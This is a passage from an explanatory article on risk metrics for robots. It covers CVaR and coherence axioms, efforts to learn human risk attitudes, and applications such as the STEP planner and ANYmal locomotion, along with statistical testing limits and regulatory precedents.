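In the simpler 2017 game, ten people used a joystick to follow a car that chose one of five speed settings every two seconds, while a bar on the screen counted down to the next choice. Majumdar and colleagues found that pruning beat the risk-neutral model for eight of the ten, by as much as 30 per cent. For one of the other two, its error was about twice as large, because it left almost every distribution in the envelope. The countdown probably affected how people drove. One cautious participant dropped back shortly before each change and then closed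 up again, which requires knowing when the change is coming.

### People who break the axioms

Both versions search among all coherent metrics, not just the distortion metrics that Majumdar and Pavone recommend for robots. The cautious driver's metric is coherent but is not a distortion metric. The lead car was equally likely to brake or accelerate, so under A6 a loss of 100 must score the same whether it comes with braking or with acceleration. Under the driver's envelope, the loss scores about 85 with braking. With acceleration it scores at most about 50, because the envelope always gives braking a probability of at least one half.

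People's choices between Ellsberg's urns also conflict with A6. If one treats red and black as equally likely in the unknown urn, both urns offer an even chance of $10, yet people prefer one. Distortion metrics therefore cannot account for this preference, and neither can expected utility (averaging a transformed cost).

Even the coherent metrics cannot represent some common behaviour. Many people will gamble to avoid a sure loss. Suppose someone would rather risk losing 100 on a coin toss than lose 50 for certain, whether the loss falls on heads or tails. To match these preferences, a coherent metric would have to score each bet below 50. But taking both bets together means a certain loss of 100, so A4 requires their scores to total at least 100.

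*Prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, allows for this. In the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give losses extra weight and exaggerate small probabilities. Each additional unit of loss also matters less to them. In a standard version, which raises losses to the power 0.88, losing 100 is only about 1.84 times as bad as losing 50, so an even chance of losing 100 can seem better than a sure loss of 50.

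Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, built such behaviour into IRL. Their method estimates a few numbers for each person, including how much more heavily that person weighs losses than gains. They object that the coherent-metric approach does not separate what people want from how they decide. Singh and colleagues object that Ratliff and Mazumdar's method requires fixing the form of the model in advance.

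Ratliff and Mazumdar's own tests give some support to the second objection. When they fitted an entropic model to a simulated agent that followed prospect theory, the average error was more than three times as large as with the right model. All their tests used simulated agents, including simulated passengers deciding whether to accept a ride at the current price, so they show that the method can recover attitudes of a kind it already assumes, but not that real people have those attitudes.

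### Should a robot copy what it learns?

A robot can predict how cautious people will be without being as cautious itself. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) used prospect theory to predict people's choices as a robot arm helped them stack cups. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, for an average of 21. In a laboratory test, ten people built the stable tower in three-quarters of the trials. When the arm predicted this preference, it got in their way less, and each person and the arm finished sooner, than when it predicted that people would choose the higher average.

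Kwon and colleagues call the stable tower a suboptimal choice. But a robot that minimised CVaR, counting points as negative costs, would also choose it at any α below about 0.988. Whether the choice is a mistake depends on which risk metric is right, so we can't work out which metric a robot should use from people's behaviour alone.

There is a reasonable case for copying people when they bear the risk themselves. A passenger may want a driverless car to leave the same gap he would. But the cautious driver in the simulator acted as if the lead car would brake with a probability of at least 0.5, when the true probability was 0.3. A car with good records of the lead car's behaviour should correct that belief while still allowing for the passenger's dislike of risk, but the fitted envelope does not separate the two. A bold driver also puts other road users at risk, and they may not share his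 attitude. The ten drivers differed widely, so the Robot Certification Agency would also have to decide whose level of caution to require.

### Later attempts to learn risk attitudes

Many actions add no information, because they rule out only distributions that earlier actions have already excluded. Chen and colleagues therefore let the lead car favour manoeuvres that are likely to produce informative reactions. On six simulated systems, this made learning faster and more consistent. With human drivers, they could not easily compare the two methods in separate runs, because people tend to change their driving style between sessions to "do better". This tendency conflicts with the whole approach's assumption that a person's envelope stays fixed.

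Two related papers describe methods that learn from people's behaviour but do not infer their risk metric. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a distribution of rewards from an expert's behaviour but choose the risk metric themselves, usually CVaR at a level of 0.05. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) describes a way to map hazards from videos of people, using the places they avoid and the detours they take. Such a map shows where people see danger, but not how much expected cost they would accept to avoid it.

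In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) return to the problem of separating what people value from how they treat uncertainty. Their program learns from choices between pairs of robot movements among pedestrians, where each movement has a range of possible outcomes. When simulated users followed prospect theory, a program that assumed expected utility chose worse movements than one that allowed for prospect theory. When the users averaged over the possible outcomes, the expected-utility program did better, because the prospect-theory program had extra parameters to learn from the same data. Tung and colleagues have not yet tested either program on real people.

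## How was the proposal received, and do robots use it?

The Scopus database has counted at least 116 citations of Majumdar and Pavone's paper, but most of the researchers who build on it use only part of it.

Akella and colleagues write that their survey "draws inspiration" from Majumdar and Pavone's proposal. They recommend metrics that focus on the tail of the cost distribution, but they require only the four axioms of coherence and omit comonotone additivity (A5). One of the metrics they cover, *Entropic Value at Risk* (EVaR), satisfies those four axioms but fails A5. EVaR is the worst expected cost over every distribution within a set distance of the stated one, and at a given α it is never lower than CVaR. For a 4 per cent chance of losing 100, with α = 0.05, CVaR is 80 and EVaR is about 97. Akella and colleagues call the best choice of metric an open question, and think even VaR is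 useful in some cases.

Wang and Chapman, who want the choice of risk metric to depend on the application, are further from the proposal. Their examples include reservoirs that must not overflow and cancer treatments that must spare healthy cells, where few people would state the costs in money. They also list a weighted sum of mean and variance as something a designer might reasonably want to reduce, whereas Majumdar and Pavone reject that metric outright because it can penalise unexpectedly good outcomes.

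Xiao, Dufek and Murphy start from the hazards instead, using logic and probability to work out a robot's motion risk. They sort hazards by whether each depends on where the robot is, what it is doing or the whole path it has taken. They object that planners simply assume that risk adds up along a path. Their approach can be combined with the axioms, since a model of hazards can supply the probabilities of different costs and a risk metric can then turn those costs into a score. But if a hazard depends on the whole path, a planner that scores each place separately will get the probabilities wrong, whichever metric it uses.

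### The same risk level, three behaviours

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, applied CVaR to psychology. They cite Majumdar and Pavone on time consistency and for the result that every distortion metric can be built from CVaRs. They fitted a CVaR model to 792 people who had each played 200 rounds of a game with two linked choices and drifting odds. For 40.2 per cent of the players, the model fitted better than one based on averages, after a penalty for its extra parameters. Some of these players' behaviour that the simpler model explained as habit or slow learning looked like reluctance to try an option they knew less about.

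Their simulations matter more for robots. An agent on a grid gains 3 if it leaves on the right, loses 2 if it leaves on the left and loses 15 if it falls into lava at the bottom. Any move may knock it downwards, and moves to the right do so twice as often. Gagne and Dayan set α at 0.18 and applied CVaR in three ways:

| How the agent applies CVaR | What it does |
|---|---|
| Judges the whole trip at the start and keeps to that plan | Heads for the goal, even from the row above the lava |
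| Applies the same α in each state to everything that could still happen | Sets out for the goal, but turns back after being knocked down |
| Nests one-step CVaRs | Quits at once |

The nested method, which Majumdar and Pavone recommend, is the most cautious here. In another example, with α = 0.1, a nested agent chooses a certain loss of 4 over a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of gaining 2, because the gamble also has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing 5 after a chain of unlikely steps.

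### Caves, steps and a walking robot

*STEP* (Fan, Otsu and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to the full proposal. It describes a planner for robots that explore rough ground, which the team tested in an abandoned subway and a lava tube. The software estimates how difficult or dangerous each patch of ground would be to cross, allowing for slopes, slipping, collisions and errors in the robot's position. It then calculates the CVaR of each patch and searches the resulting map for a route. A second planner works out the robot's movements only a short way ahead, because solving the whole problem over a long route would take too long.

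They nest one-step CVaRs and, like Majumdar and Pavone, appeal to axioms and time consistency. If the robot learns nothing about the patches ahead as it travels, the nested score is the sum of the patches' CVaRs.

That sum is right if a single positioning error would make every patch dangerous at once. If the hazards are independent, like separate loose rocks, the sum is too cautious, just as two full deposits are too cautious for two robots that fail independently.

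The planner ran on wheeled and four-legged robots in the Subterranean Challenge, a contest for underground robots organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. The final course included low cave openings and a flight of stairs behind a narrow doorway, where a wheeled robot could easily fail to detect the drop. Akella and colleagues, who include two of the planner's developers, report that in simulation a lower α led to longer, safer routes, while at α = 1, which amounts to using the average, the robot more often crossed ground of moderate to high risk. They describe the field results as qualitative. The contest is good evidence that a robot can plan with CVaR in real time, but weaker evidence that CVaR kept it safer than an average would have.

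A follow-up, *STEP* (2023), adds the type of terrain to the map and keeps the single setting that makes the whole system bolder or more cautious. An operator can change the setting during a mission, and the software can relax it if the robot finds no acceptable path. Changing the setting stops a cautious robot from getting stuck, but it weakens the case for time consistency, which depends on the robot judging later steps by the standards it planned with. A deposit calculated for the cautious setting would also be too small once the robot relaxed the setting.

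In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) made risk an adjustable setting for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Their program learns to predict the whole distribution of future rewards in each state, whereas the usual method predicts only the average. A risk metric then turns that distribution into the score the robot learns to improve. They justified their choice of distortion metrics with Majumdar and Pavone's argument that these have sensible properties for robots.

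They used both CVaR and the *Wang metric*, which reweights good and bad outcomes according to a setting they varied from −1.5 to 1.5. At 1.5, the worst 5 per cent of outcomes get about 44 per cent of the weight in the score. At 0 they get 5 per cent, and at −1.5 they get less than 0.1 per cent.

The risk-seeking half of this range violates subadditivity (A4), as do the preferences of people who gamble to avoid a sure loss. At −1.5, for example, an even chance of losing 100 scores only about 6.7. Schneider and colleagues also apply the metric anew in each state to all future rewards, which is the second method in the table above. They therefore adopt the family of metrics but not the nesting that would make the metrics time consistent.

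In simulation, the cautious robot came down a steep staircase safely on every attempt and did not try to climb a 55-centimetre barrier or step into an 85-centimetre pit. The bold robot attempted all three. It usually got over the barrier, but it fell on the stairs more than half the time and often crashed in the pit. On the real ANYmal, the risk setting also changed how the robot handled steps of different heights.

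Learning the whole distribution did not by itself make the robot perform much worse. When Schneider and colleagues trained it to improve the plain average, without a risk metric, it earned an average reward of 27.62, against 27.86 for the standard method. They also tried to make the robot cautious by adjusting its rewards, which is close to what Majumdar and Pavone call cost function hacking. When they applied the Wang metric to the separate reward terms, they could train a robot only for settings between −0.25 and 0.25. This supports Majumdar and Pavone's complaint about cost function hacking, but only for one way of adjusting rewards on one task.

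Schneider and colleagues leave the risk setting to an operator or a higher-level planner, because they think no single attitude to risk suits every situation. More recently, Zeng and Dixit (2025) tried to automate such adjustments in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*. They combine risk-aware training with a bandit algorithm, which tries several options and learns from the results which to prefer. Dixit's Practice Lab lists the paper for ICRA 2026, a major robotics conference.

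CVaR has also helped Cassie, a two-legged robot, stay within the boundaries of a path. Its controller relied on a simplified model of walking, and the engineers treated the model's errors as random. In simulations that Akella and colleagues describe, the robot left the safe area when its safety filter used the average error and stayed inside when the filter used CVaR. The real Cassie then successfully followed a corrected path. The engineers did not know how likely each error was, so they calculated CVaR by assuming that all errors within a measured range were equally likely.

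### What Majumdar and Pavone did next

Not all of this came from the 2017 paper. Pavone had already published work on planning with CVaR in 2015 and 2016, and Gagne and Dayan based some of their grid calculations on the 2015 method. A robot's use of CVaR may come more from these algorithms, or from finance, than from the six axioms.

Majumdar and Pavone kept using such metrics for a time. In 2018, with Singh and Chow, they published a time-consistent method for controlling a system that repeatedly plans a short way ahead. In 2019, Pavone, Sharma and others published a paper on planning with an uncertain model, which Gagne and Dayan cite as an application of modern risk metrics.

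Majumdar has since worked on a different safeguard. *Robots That Know When They Don't Know* describes planners based on language models that ask a person for help when uncertain, with statistical guarantees on their performance. A risk metric ranks the plans a robot already has, and asking for help gives the robot another option when it can't judge any of them well.

### Too few accidents to average

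To calculate a CVaR, an engineer has to know how likely the worst costs are, but robots seldom incur them. The earlier gamble, with a 1 per cent chance of losing 900, has a CVaR of 180 at α = 0.05. An engineer who tests it 100 times has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no losses and estimating the CVaR as 0, and a 26 per cent chance of seeing two or more and estimating it as at least 360.

The mean is no easier to estimate here. Its true value is 9, but the same samples would give an estimate of either 0 or at least 18. VaR would be 0 in almost every sample, but only because it leaves out the accident. This trade-off underlies Shapiro and Li's result about rare, extreme costs.

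One reply is to calculate a limit that probably holds, and to give up on an exact estimate. If N independent runs all cost at most x, an engineer can be confident that a further run will exceed x with probability at most ε. The level of confidence is

1 − (1 − ε)^N

Akella and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that avoided obstacles in all 50 test runs. By this formula, they could be about 99.5 per cent confident that it would stay safe at least 90 per cent of the time. In a similar test with 300 runs and ε = 0.01, the limit agreed with the results of 20,000 more runs.

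The difficulty is the number of runs the formula requires. Akella and colleagues say that industrial standards may allow a failure probability of only one in ten thousand, one in a million or one in a billion. At 95 per cent confidence, these require about 30,000, 3 million and 3 billion runs respectively, all without a failure. To reduce the number, they suggest designing tests more cleverly or using what engineers already know about the system.

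Even then, the formula limits only VaR. Limiting CVaR as well requires knowing the largest possible cost. Suppose 300 runs each cost no more than 10, so the chance of a higher cost is probably at most 1 per cent. If no cost can exceed 1,000, the CVaR at α = 0.05 is at most 208. If the largest possible cost is a million, the limit rises to about 200,000, although the test results are the same. The guarantee then depends mostly on an assumption about the worst accident, which the tests could not reveal.

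Akella and colleagues compared two programs that steer a simulated car through a left turn, with 1,000 runs each. The first kept the car in its lane in 97.5 per cent of runs and the second in 86.3 per cent. The second had the better average score, so a designer who used the mean would have picked it, even though it left the lane more than five times as often. The first program did better on CVaR over the worst 15 per cent of runs, but it also did better on a simple count of successful runs.

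With the better program, the car left its lane in only 2.5 per cent of runs, so the cost exceeded in only 5 per cent of runs must have been within the lane limit. But when the researchers allowed for sampling error, their upper limit on that cost was outside the lane. So 1,000 runs were not enough to guarantee that the car would stay in its lane at least 95 per cent of the time.

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent and that conditions stay the same. A robot crossing a hillside meets similar ground from one step to the next, and its choice of route changes the hazards it faces. Akella and colleagues treat estimation when these assumptions fail as an open problem.

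### An officially approved metric?

Majumdar and Pavone suggested that regulators might one day require robots to use "officially-approved" risk metrics. They cited the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, as a precedent, and wrote that it replaced VaR with CVaR in 2014. The committee proposed the change in 2012 but did not adopt the final standard until January 2016.

The precedent is still real, and a bank's capital requirement is much like the deposit in Majumdar and Pavone's thought experiment. But the committee kept VaR for checking banks' models against actual results, because a supervisor can simply count the days on which losses exceed it. Banks also have daily records of gains and losses in money, whereas a company with a new robot has few accidents to learn from and would first have to put a price on an injury.

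Rules for robots have taken a different approach. The machinery standards that Akella and colleagues cite, such as ISO 12100, guide manufacturers in assessing hazards, and researchers usually adapt them case by case. Wang and Chapman note that the International Organization for Standardization defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which allows for judgements in words as well as numbers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its safety benchmark, but this doesn't settle how to compare a car that has many minor collisions with one that has a few terrible ones.

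When industrial standards do give a number, as in the one-in-a-million requirements, that number limits the probability of failure. In Majumdar and Pavone's terms, this is a chance constraint, and therefore a limit on VaR, the metric that the Basel Committee moved away from.

Insurers have a more direct reason to price a robot's risk. The insurer Allstate sponsored *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford study of the risks of driverless vehicles. Pavone was one of the advisers.
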